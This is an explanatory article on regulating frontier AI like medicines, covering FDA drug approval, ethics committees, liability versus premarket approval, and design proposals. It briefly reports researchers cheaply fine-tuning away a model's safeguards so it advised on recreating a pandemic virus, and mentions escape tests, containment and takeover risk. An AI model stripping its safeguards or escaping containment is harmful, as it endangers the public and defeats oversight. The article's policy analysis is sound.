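# Regulating AI like medicines: premarket approval and ethics committees for AI development

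## How medicines are approved, and how the idea reached AI

Premarket approval is permission that a firm must obtain before it sells or releases a product. Medicines are the most familiar case. In most countries, a company must test a new drug and submit the results to a government agency for approval before selling it. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the European Medicines Agency does the corresponding work in the European Union. Separately, committees of scientists and lay people review the ethics of testing the drug on people.

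Since the late 2010s, some researchers, politicians and campaigners have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence. The developer of a powerful system would have to show a regulator that it is safe before releasing it, or perhaps before building it. The usual slogan for this is "an FDA for AI". Most of the recent proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some supporters worry mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others are concerned with harm to the people who use the product, which is closer to what drug regulators deal with every day.

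### From laboratory to pharmacy

A new drug starts as a molecule that a company thinks may treat a disease. Before testing it in people, the company studies its toxicity, traditionally in animals. American law required animal tests until 2022, when, according to Senator Booker's office, Congress gave developers the option of using cell-based tests, organ chips (small devices that hold living human cells) and computer models. The FDA's rules kept the old wording for almost four more years, until the FDA (2026) replaced "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies" in September. Animal studies remain lawful, and the standard of evidence has not changed.

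The first review comes before human trials, years before any sale. The company files an Investigational New Drug application with its toxicity results, manufacturing details, any earlier human data and the protocol, which is the written plan of each study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then has 30 days to review it. The team can let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", an order to delay or stop them. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the volunteers, unqualified investigators, and an application with too little information about the dangers. Holds are rare. More often the agency comments on the design and lets the company proceed, and the company may ignore the comments as long as the trial meets federal standards.

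In Phase I, researchers test how much of the drug the human body can tolerate and what its immediate side effects are. The participants are mostly healthy volunteers, though researchers test cancer drugs on patients with the relevant cancer. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to patients and look for side effects and early signs that it works. These groups are too small to establish a benefit, and the results mainly help researchers design the next round. Phase III tests whether the drug helps a defined group of patients. Its trials are larger and longer, so they also provide most of the safety data and are the most likely to reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

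| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |
| IV (after approval) | Several thousand patients | Varies | Does not apply |

The FDA's percentages, multiplied together, imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. The order of the phases limits the harm to participants, since a drug that is toxic at a useful dose will usually fail in a trial of a few dozen people rather than a few thousand.

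For decades the FDA normally expected two successful large trials, because a second trial makes it less likely that an ineffective drug will pass by chance. According to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), one trial of a substance that does nothing will wrongly favour it 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both do so only about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary, then senior officials at the agency, nevertheless announced in February 2026 that the default would become one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as a well-understood biological mechanism. They argue that modern developers seldom choose substances blindly, and that a second trial adds little if both have a poor comparison group or a badly chosen measure of success. The agency can still demand two trials, for instance where the drug's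 mechanism is obscure. The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds. BioPharma Dive counted 49 new medicines in 2020, and more than half of them had reached the market on a single pivotal trial.

The company then submits an application file, which Americans call a New Drug Application and regulators elsewhere often call a dossier. It must contain everything from the preclinical data to the last Phase III result, including studies done abroad and the proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the review team first checks that the file is complete and can refuse to accept it if it is not. The team then has 6 to 10 months to review it. Each specialist reviews one part, a supervisor in the same discipline checks the work, and inspectors visit the trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. In difficult cases the agency may convene an advisory committee of outside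 experts, including a patient representative, and the public can comment at its meeting. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The agency often asks for further analysis or a new study before it will approve the drug, and the company can comply, appeal or give up.

After approving a drug, the FDA often orders further trials, known as Phase IV, and collects reports of side effects from companies, doctors and patients. But it has less leverage over companies by then. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a count of 85 post-approval study commitments attached to drugs approved in 2008. Companies had fulfilled 26 of them five years later.

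### Where the ethics committee comes in

In addition to passing the FDA's 30-day review, a first human trial needs permission from an ethics committee. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and it is a panel of scientists and non-scientists at a hospital or research institution. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) notes that no trial can start until both the FDA and the IRB have reviewed it.

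The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*, the federal rules for drug and device trials, lets the committee approve a study, require changes or reject it. The committee must review each ongoing study at least once a year, and it can suspend or end one that breaks the committee's conditions or has brought unexpected serious harm to participants. The institution's managers may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

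The committee can approve a study only if it finds that the researchers have minimized risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that participants are selected fairly, and that each participant will give informed consent. It should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", an exclusion that is important for anyone who wants to adapt these committees to AI. Under this rule, the committee has no ground to refuse a trial that is safe for its volunteers but produces knowledge that is dangerous to everyone else. The system exists to protect the people in the study, and there is little evidence on how well it does so.

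That focus comes from its history. In 1947, American judges convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners and set out the Nuremberg Code, which made the subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), first adopted in 1964 and revised many times, gave the medical profession its own principles for research on people. Since 1975 it has included review by an independent committee. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the study was exposed, a national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, which named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

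### Three American laws

The FDA did not begin with a veto. Congress built it up over more than half a century, mostly in response to deaths.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but a manufacturer did not have to show the government anything before selling. Officials could act only after a drug was on sale, and they had to prove that its label was false. After the government seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court held that false claims of a cure fell outside the law. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false therapeutic claims made with intent to defraud, so officials now had to prove what the seller knew. Meadows describes the case of Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had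 used it, but the jury found in his favor.

The second step followed a mass poisoning in 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the poison, but the law did not require any. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within a set period, the drug was approved automatically.

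The thalidomide case showed how much then depended on one official. A German firm had marketed the drug as a sleeping pill from 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, in 1960. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite dozens of visits from the company that held the American rights. Reports of severe birth defects arrived from Europe in 1961. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of affected children at 10,000 or more.

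Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as proof that it was safe. The FDA also had to explicitly approve each application before the drug could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on the market if the agency didn't respond. The amendments also required informed consent from trial participants and the reporting of adverse events.

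Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, retells these episodes as a model for governing AI. They illustrate what a veto can prevent, but we can't tell from one famous success how often the same veto holds back a good drug. Javorsky concedes that regulators who fear blame for a bad approval have helped make drug development slower and more expensive.

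### Testing plus a veto

The arrangement that came out of 1962 is an example of approval regulation. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define this as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step.

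The two features strengthen each other. A firm that cannot sell without satisfactory results has to care how the regulator wants the tests done, which lets the regulator write detailed rules for them. Since the regulator's standard is usually higher than the firm's own, the firm also tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies seek approval repeatedly and earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a system comes from the experiments that precede the decision.

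People who talk about "licensing AI" or "auditing AI" often mean something weaker than premarket approval, or at least different from it. A licence is permission to operate as a company or to carry out an activity, such as training a large model. A government can grant one based on staff, security and procedures, without examining any particular product. An audit is an outside examination against some standard, and a firm that does badly can keep selling unless a law attaches consequences to the result. A disclosure duty requires a firm to report what it found, but not to wait for a reply. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed a disclosure duty. Developers of certain powerful models had to send test results to the government, but the reporting rule did not let officials block a release.

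Government testing also differs from approval. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this point about the UK's AI Safety Institute in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*. Developers had agreed to give the institute early access to their models, but the institute then had to find the dangers itself. Under the FDA's system, the developer has to make the case for safety, and the product stays off the market if that case is weak.

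### What makes it work for drugs

A veto over products only works if the regulator can tell what the product is, who makes it and whether the tests took place. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that drug regulation mostly meets and outsiders tend to take for granted.

- **An identifiable product.** The thing that needs permission is the molecule, more than the firm, and the law defines categories such as "Investigational New Drug" and "New Molecular Entity" to pin it down.
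- **Identifiable firms.** Drug development is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule. Regulators therefore generally know who is developing what, even where several contractors share the work.
- **Measurable risks.** In theory an infinite number of things could go wrong with a drug. In practice reviewers know where to look for most of them. Liver damage is the standard example, because so many drugs pass through the liver and decades of research have produced ways to measure the harm and estimate its probability. Trials are also large enough for many side effects to turn up at a rate that statistics can handle.
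- **Observable testing.** It is hard to run a clinical trial in secret. The drug is on file with the FDA, the work takes place in hospitals under their own regulators, and outside scientists and statisticians help to plan and analyse it.
- **Observable development.** It is also hard to sell a new medicine in secret, since insurers generally pay only for products on their lists and drug enforcement agencies pursue unauthorised manufacture. There are leaks at the edges, such as nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis.
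- **A supportive industry structure.** There are many drug companies, but not too many to keep track of, and only a few work on any one disease. Doctors and other health professionals bring standards of their own, on which the regulator relies.

Regulation itself partly created several of these conditions. Molecules are easy to identify and trials are easy to observe because the law makes companies register them, and hardly any of this system existed in 1906. Regulation might therefore create a condition that a field lacks today. The last condition is the least certain. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation depends in part on an industry having few dominant firms, but they say nobody has proved it.

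### The idea reaches AI

The comparison between AI and medicines predates ChatGPT. In 2017 Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, published "An FDA for Algorithms". In a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), he likens complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. He expects dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those in the FDA's past, and thinks it would be better to learn from that history than to repeat it. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called for "FDA-style drug trials" for algorithms. Trigger points would determine which code needs review and how closely, much as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than supplements. In a January 2022 American poll, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

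The idea reached national politics in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI oversight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment" and weighs risks against benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape. Marcus's proposal resembles drug approval fairly closely, while Altman's adds a licence for the developer's work as a whole, which is not part of the FDA's approval of a single drug.

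In June, Lucy Powell, a spokesperson for Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, told the *Guardian* that developers should need a licence to build large language models, according to Fox News. She pointed to medicine and nuclear power as examples of how to do it. Her proposal would require approval before a model is built, much earlier than the release decision that Marcus had in mind.

In December 2023 Dunlop and Merlin Stein, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, published *Safe before sale*, a more detailed study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. Stein told Hendrix that they saw five features worth borrowing: oversight that increases with risk and novelty, contact between developer and regulator throughout development, wide access to information, a burden of proof that rests on the developer, and an effort to balance safety against innovation. Political conditions were already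 becoming less favorable. By July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought premarket enforcement of any kind "a distant prospect" in the United States, with Congress divided and many Silicon Valley venture capitalists supporting deregulation.

The idea came back in 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, called for such regulation. More surprisingly, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president who had revoked Executive Order 14110, also raised the idea.

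## Why require permission before release instead of penalties after harm

Most products reach the market without official permission. If a ladder collapses, the injured person can sue the manufacturer, and the risk of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to build sound ladders. Nobody has to test every design in advance, and the people who know the product best decide whether to sell it. Supporters of premarket approval for AI have to explain why this arrangement would not be enough for a frontier model.

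Supporters of premarket approval argue that the developer knows more about the system than the public does and earns money by releasing it early, while most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. They add that in the worst cases the harm would exceed everything the developer owns, and some of it would be permanent. A later penalty would then be too small to deter the release and would come too late to repair the damage. They conclude that the developer should have to show that the system is safe enough before releasing it.

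The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under liability, the product can go on sale anyway, and the victim later has to show that it caused the injury. Under approval, the product stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. American drug law moved from liability to approval between 1906 and 1962.

### How much the developer knows

A developer runs its own tests and sees the results before anyone else. But it may still know too little. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that models acquire abilities that nobody programmed, some of which surprise their makers. They describe an experiment with a model that Meta had trained for an estimated 5 million dollars and equipped with safeguards against dangerous requests. Researchers at MIT spent about 200 dollars on further training, which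 removed the safeguards, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a pandemic virus. (Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon.)

If developers also lack some of the relevant information, forcing them to reveal what they know would not be enough. Someone would also have to make them find out more. This reason for compulsory testing differs somewhat from the usual complaint that companies hide things.

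The same experiment is relevant to whether a mistake can be reversed. Arbel and colleagues put the size of Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of 2023, at about 140 gigabytes, which a household connection can download in a little over an hour. A regulator can order a bad drug off pharmacy shelves, but it has no comparable way to collect the copies of a file. In the most extreme case, human extinction, penalties would be impossible because nobody would be left to bring a claim, judge it or pay.

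### An invented example

Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 percent chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of harm. The numbers are made up, and whether anyone could estimate such a probability is a separate problem. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

The developer is worth 1 trillion dollars. If the disaster happens, the courts can take everything it has and no more, so its expected liability is

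0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

The developer gains from releasing the model whenever it expects a profit above 10 billion dollars. Society gains only if the total benefits, including those to users, exceed 100 billion. If the profit is 30 billion and users gain another 20 billion, the developer will release the model even though the expected harm is twice the total benefit.

A smaller firm, worth 1 billion dollars, faces an even lower expected liability of 10 million for the same danger. Optimism also reduces the liability a firm expects. If the trillion-dollar firm believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, it expects to pay only 100 million dollars. Even if it were rich enough to pay for all the harm, it would set aside only 1 billion for a risk with an expected cost of 100 billion. Liability therefore would not work if the developer underestimated the danger, however wealthy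 it was.

A regulator with a veto can compare the full 100 billion with the benefits, because its decision does not depend on what the developer could pay. The regulator still needs a decent estimate of the risk and may be too cautious.

### What the proponents ask for

In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), the Future of Life Institute proposed that before deploying a system above some threshold of capability, a developer should have to provide "evidence sufficient to demonstrate that the system does not present an undue risk" to individuals, communities or society. The developer would also have to show that the system's expected benefits outweigh its risks and side effects. This second requirement resembles the FDA's demand that a drug be effective as well as safe. A nearly useless system could fail it even if the danger were small.

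Besides approval, the institute wanted audits of a developer's safety and security plans before large training runs, monitoring throughout a system's life, and a ban on openly publishing the most powerful systems unless they met especially strict requirements. It compared the audits to the biocontainment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, Hinton said that a company cannot just invent a drug and sell it. It has to convince the FDA, which he said takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and he argued that AI needs at least that kind of requirement. He had recently attended a closed briefing for American senators where the same idea came up. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) described the proposal to American readers as an "FDA-style approval system", and two Chinese outlets published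 fuller accounts, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

Hinton has two other reasons for wanting this soon. First, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI, and he guesses that only a year or two remains before the situation becomes much worse, though he calls this speculation. Second, according to 虎嗅网, he thinks large AI firms like to endorse reasonable regulation in general but tend to dislike it once it becomes specific. Fortune reported that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess", and complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any.

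Hinton does not want to stop AI and rejects the comparison of regulation to a brake. In remarks reported by R&D World, Hinton said "Regulation is like the steering wheel" and compared development to the accelerator. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the proposal, because a requirement that costs a billion dollars and takes years of testing would slow companies down. Supporters have to argue that the delay is worth it.

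### What the formal models add

Economists and political scientists have modeled parts of this argument mathematically. Their models show which assumptions each conclusion depends on, but not how dangerous AI is.

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) draws on a model that Carpenter and Michael Ting published in 2007. In the model, the firm starts out knowing more than the regulator about how good its product is, and it can run costly experiments whose results everyone sees. For example, a firm might be willing to launch once it is 80 percent sure that its product is safe, while the regulator insists on 95 percent. The firm would stop testing at 80 percent if the regulator couldn't veto the launch, but the veto forces it to keep testing or give up.

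Carpenter says that whether the extra testing is worth the money depends partly on how valuable the results are to everyone else. The assumption that the experiments are public also matters a lot, and Carpenter admits that it is not quite true even of drugs, since companies sometimes have trial records that the regulator lacks. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without any outsider knowing, so it could run many tests and submit only the flattering ones unless the law gave the regulator access.

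In a 2022 paper that Carpenter cites, Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani compare prior approval, later withdrawal and liability. They assume that a product is tested before release and that learning continues afterwards, so it can be withdrawn if enough bad news arrives. They find that liability is useful where an activity brings little benefit to outsiders. Where those benefits are large, the threat of damages can deter firms from something society wants, and it is better not to impose liability. They also find that a regulator who uses prior approval should set a fairly lenient standard, but this advice is hard to apply to a product that nobody can recall.

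*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), whose model is the closest to the AI debate, found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. If tests were cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. A new version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds instead that a compulsory trial on a limited group of users, followed by approval or withdrawal, achieves the best outcome, and that liability does not.

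The newer result depends on disagreement about risk. Let *v* be the value of the product to one user, after subtracting any harm to that user. Let *h* be the expected harm that each additional user causes to every household, and let *N* be the number of households. The developer may suffer like an ordinary household (χ = 1) or not at all (χ = 0). Society should allow the release if

*v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*h*,

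but an unregulated developer will go ahead if

*v* ≥ χ*h*.

In a country of 100 million households, even a developer that suffers along with everyone else would tolerate about 100 million times as much harm as society should.

Liability for the harm adds the missing *N* to the developer's calculation. This fully solves the problem if the developer and the regulator agree about *h*, but a developer whose estimate of *h* is too low will still release products that society would refuse. The government could instead charge a tax in advance. But the right tax is higher for more optimistic developers, and nobody can observe a developer's beliefs, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator only needs its own estimate of the harm to set it.

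Guerreiro and colleagues also consider people who ignore the harm a product does to themselves, such as a user who enjoys a chatbot's convenience and overlooks what constant reliance does to memory. Such users will pay more than the product is really worth to them, which widens the gap between what the developer does and what society needs. Compulsory trials followed by a decision still give the best result.

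This result calls for caution, partly because the model has only one developer and so leaves out races between competitors. It has two periods, and the developer can completely reverse the first release. If the release is irreversible, the trial has no later decision to inform, and the regulator must allow or forbid the product based on what it already believes. The model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so an overcautious regulator would appear right by definition. Opponents of approval dispute the assumption that the regulator is right. The economists mention regulatory capture and compliance costs but leave both out of the mathematics.

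### Liability and insurance

The economists themselves say that liability works well when developers know far more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the dangers, and courts can enforce the damages. They think American policy, which relies on lawsuits and existing consumer protection, makes sense if those conditions hold.

Supporters of liability can also argue that courts judge harm that has already happened, whereas regulators have to predict it, and that lawsuits don't hold back harmless products. If firms could not pay for the harm they caused, the law could require them to carry insurance. In the invented example, an insurer that covered the whole 10 trillion dollars would charge at least 100 billion, so the developer would face the true cost of the release in advance. Courts could also award punitive damages for small accidents that might easily have been large ones,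 so that firms take the greater danger into account before it happens.

Supporters of penalties backed by compulsory insurance deny that penalties must be too small or too late. Proponents of approval answer that no insurer has 10 trillion dollars either, so a loss that large would bankrupt the insurer instead of the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. If uninsurable products were kept off the market, compulsory insurance would become a form of premarket approval run by insurers, who have no financial reason to care about losses their policies don't cover.

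Premarket approval and liability for harm are compatible. Carpenter observes that many industries have both, including medicine, where the threat of lawsuits influences how doctors use drugs that the FDA has approved.

### Disclosure and outside audits

Others accept that the public knows too little, but instead of a veto they favor making developers publish their test results and letting independent auditors examine the systems. Customers, journalists, investors and courts could then respond. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues look to outside scrutiny in other industries, such as the American transport safety board's analysis of crashes involving self-driving cars.

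A large advantage of this approach is that no single agency judges every product. The AI Now Institute sees the appeal of putting the burden on companies before release, but worries that premarket approval could turn into "check-box certification", distract from enforcing existing laws and invite regulatory capture. Companies have less to gain from capturing an auditor that has no power to approve anything, though capture can still happen when developers choose and pay their own auditors.

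Proponents of approval reply that information protects mainly the people who can act on it. In the economists' model, a well-informed buyer pays less for a product that harms its user, but knowing that the product harms strangers does not change what the buyer will pay. A customer who reads that a model could help a terrorist still has a good reason to buy it for bookkeeping. Some people want more than disclosure but less than full approval. An opinion article in the Financial Times, *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, uses the comparison with drugs to argue for compulsory safety tests of the largest models.

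### Existing law and release without permission

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, doubts that AI as a whole needs approval before release. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), he lists dangers in medicine, transport, privacy, weapons and other fields, and notes that many of these fields already have regulation. He borrows a distinction from Adam Thierer's 2020 book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, between technologies "born captive", in areas the law already covers, and those "born free", in areas it does not. Broughel wants governments to look at each use separately, because a rule that suits a self-driving car will make little sense for a deceptive video.

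This objection is to the idea that the model itself is the source of the danger. Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view and want the technology regulated from the research stage onwards. A general-purpose model's abilities are not specific to any industry, and nobody knows all of its uses when it is released. A medical device regulator, for example, has no reason to check whether a bookkeeping assistant can also design a weapon.

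Thierer and Neil Chilson object to prior permission more broadly. In an extract reproduced by the AI Now Institute, they call licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that would threaten American leadership in computing. On this view, people should be free to innovate until someone shows a specific harm, because delay also harms people. Broughel adds that firms have financial and reputational reasons to fix their own problems, often faster than a government would, and that licensing proposals seldom include evidence that they would work.

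Some evidence supports this confidence in firms. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before a wider release, although no approval law required it. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, told an interviewer in 2025 that with AI's risks "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". American policy has also avoided mandatory approval before release. According to a footnote in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), nothing in section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

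Opponents of prior permission mostly dispute that the harms are so large and irreversible that uncertainty should count against release. Supporters reply that learning from products after release works only if society survives the harm and can act on what it learns. People can also learn from a limited trial, at less risk. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily, but they expose more people than would be best for society, and afterwards they release some products that society would be better off withdrawing. Broughel concedes that existential risks may need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than ordinary problems.

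### A ban on superintelligence

Some people think approval is too weak. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended a pause on systems far beyond the current state of the art. In October 2025 it published a statement, which Hinton also signed, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely.

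Approval assumes that a developer can build a system, test it and then wait for an answer. Supporters of a ban think the danger may come earlier. Hinton accepts part of this. According to 虎嗅网, he said a stored model does nothing by itself, but once a company runs a very capable one to test it, everything depends on whether the containment holds. A regulator who controls only the release would not step in until after that test.

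Defenders of approval can move the check earlier, as the institute did with its audits before training. They can also argue that a strict burden of proof works as a ban until someone can supply the proof. This is true in principle, but a regulator under commercial and political pressure may accept weaker evidence, and an outright ban would leave it less to negotiate. Hinton doubts that AI can simply be stopped, because the technology is too useful and profitable and some companies and countries will not wait. They might also ignore an approval system, although a government gives up less by requiring tests than by banning the product.

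## What would need permission, and who could escape it

A drug regulator gives permission for a molecule, but nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for AI. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, lets its own engineers use it, and then sells access to other firms. One of those firms connects the model to patient records and sells it to hospitals as a tool for deciding who sees a doctor first. A regulator could require permission for the training, the finished model, the company or the hospital tool. The choice of this regulated unit determines which dangers the regulator has a chance to notice.

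| Regulated unit | What triggers review | What the regulator can catch | What the regulator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | A plan to use more than a set amount of computing power | Weak security and risky projects, before the model exists | Abilities that nobody predicted; powerful models that need less computing |
| Finished model | A plan to release it | Dangerous abilities that appear in tests | Theft or misuse before release; later changes; problems peculiar to one setting |
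| Company | Starting or continuing to develop large models | Poor security, bad management, a record of breaking rules | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| Particular use | A plan to sell or use a system for a defined purpose | Failure at that purpose and harm to the people affected | Misuse by people who never apply; the developer's own use of the model |

A company licence is the least like drug approval. It suits problems that affect everything a company does, such as poor protection against theft. A company that lies to the regulator can lose its whole business. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where American regulators follow hundreds or even thousands of figures on each institution every quarter. Banks employ staff to produce those figures, whereas AI companies have mostly developed without a regulator, so outsiders know much less about how they work. But a well-run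 company can still build a dangerous model, which may be why Altman asked the Senate for tests of individual models as well as licences.

### Permission to train and permission to deploy

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is a detailed design with two main approval points. Cole Salvador, a Harvard undergraduate, wrote it with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He took most of the structure from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and some from the FDA.

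The company first reports how much computing power it plans to use, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The total includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the company needs permission to train. The regulator can also call in a project for review if it falls slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design.

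The application describes the model, the training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The company must also forecast how capable the model will be at several points during training. The regulator compares these forecasts with test results from saved copies of the unfinished model. If the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through, the regulator can halt the training. The company has a reason to forecast honestly, since a high forecast means expensive security and a low one risks a pause.

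Salvador wants the first approval this early because thieves can steal a model as soon as training begins. Medicine has no close equivalent because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, few people would want to take a failed drug, whereas a stolen model is immediately useful. The weak point is the forecasting, since developers can predict average performance fairly well from the amount of computing, but these methods do not reliably predict sudden new abilities, which the regulator most needs to know about.

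During training, the company and the regulator agree on what the company must show before deployment. The company runs the tests afterwards, and the regulator repeats some of them with full access to the model. If the regulator approves the model, the company receives a document listing the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. A model that fails one requirement may still be approved for a narrower use.

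Salvador accepts that a first law might cover only deployment and add permission to train later, when models become more attractive to thieves. (The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act also includes a permit to train.)

### Approving models or approving uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) covers more of a model's life but is less strict at the beginning. It draws on interviews with 20 experts, and its main comparison is the FDA's review of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category. A developer would have to notify the regulator of a large training run and document the training data, but would not need approval until just before making the model widely available. In high-risk fields, a firm that builds a product on the model would need a second approval, usually from the agency that already regulates the field. In the hospital example, an AI regulator would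 review the general model and a medical regulator would review the tool.

The institute expects the first approvals to be fairly light, because there is no agreement on what makes a general-purpose model safe. Developers would begin by disclosing a lot and submitting exploratory evidence, and the regulator would set firmer requirements as it learned more. This is a sensible way to start, but an early approval would mean much less than an FDA approval, and the public might not realise that.

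In January 2024, the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* reported on a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. It concluded that the FDA's methods work best for particular applications. For example, researchers can compare a hospital tool's decisions with what happened to the patients. To approve the tool's base model in the same way, they would have to list its possible harms in advance and test for each, which the institute thinks may be impossible. It suggests that financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document those models so that others can evaluate the products built on them. The participants did not agree on everything, so these conclusions are not unanimous.

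Reviewing uses also makes it easier to consider the people a system affects. When a hospital buys an AI tool, its patients suffer if the tool makes bad decisions. The AI Now Institute calls such people the "subjects" of a system and notes that they often have much less power than its users.

Salvador thinks it would be a mistake to regulate only uses. Thieves could take a model before anyone has built an application, a company could use it privately, and an agency that reviews a hospital tool would not have enough access to the model inside it. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a risk may already have spread by the time it reaches downstream firms. These are good reasons to examine the base model, but they do not resolve the AI Now Institute's objection that the examiner may not know what to look for.

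### Models that change after approval

Altering a drug's molecule makes it a different drug, but it is much less clear when a changed AI model becomes a different model. Developers and customers can fine-tune a model, or surround it with software that gives it tools or lets it attempt a task many times. Models can also improve without any retraining. Every sufficiently capable model did so when researchers found that models solve problems better if they write out their reasoning step by step.

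Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the main obstacles to an "FDA for AI". Besides making it hard to say what needs a new approval, it weakens the evidence. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. If a thousand firms each use a slightly different version of a model, an accident with one version may be weak evidence about the others. A developer could also train a near-copy of an existing model and argue that it is not new.

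The MIT researchers spent 200 dollars removing the safeguards from Meta's model, about 0.004 percent of the original training cost. A threshold based on the computing power used in a training run would not cover their work, even though the change made the model much more dangerous.

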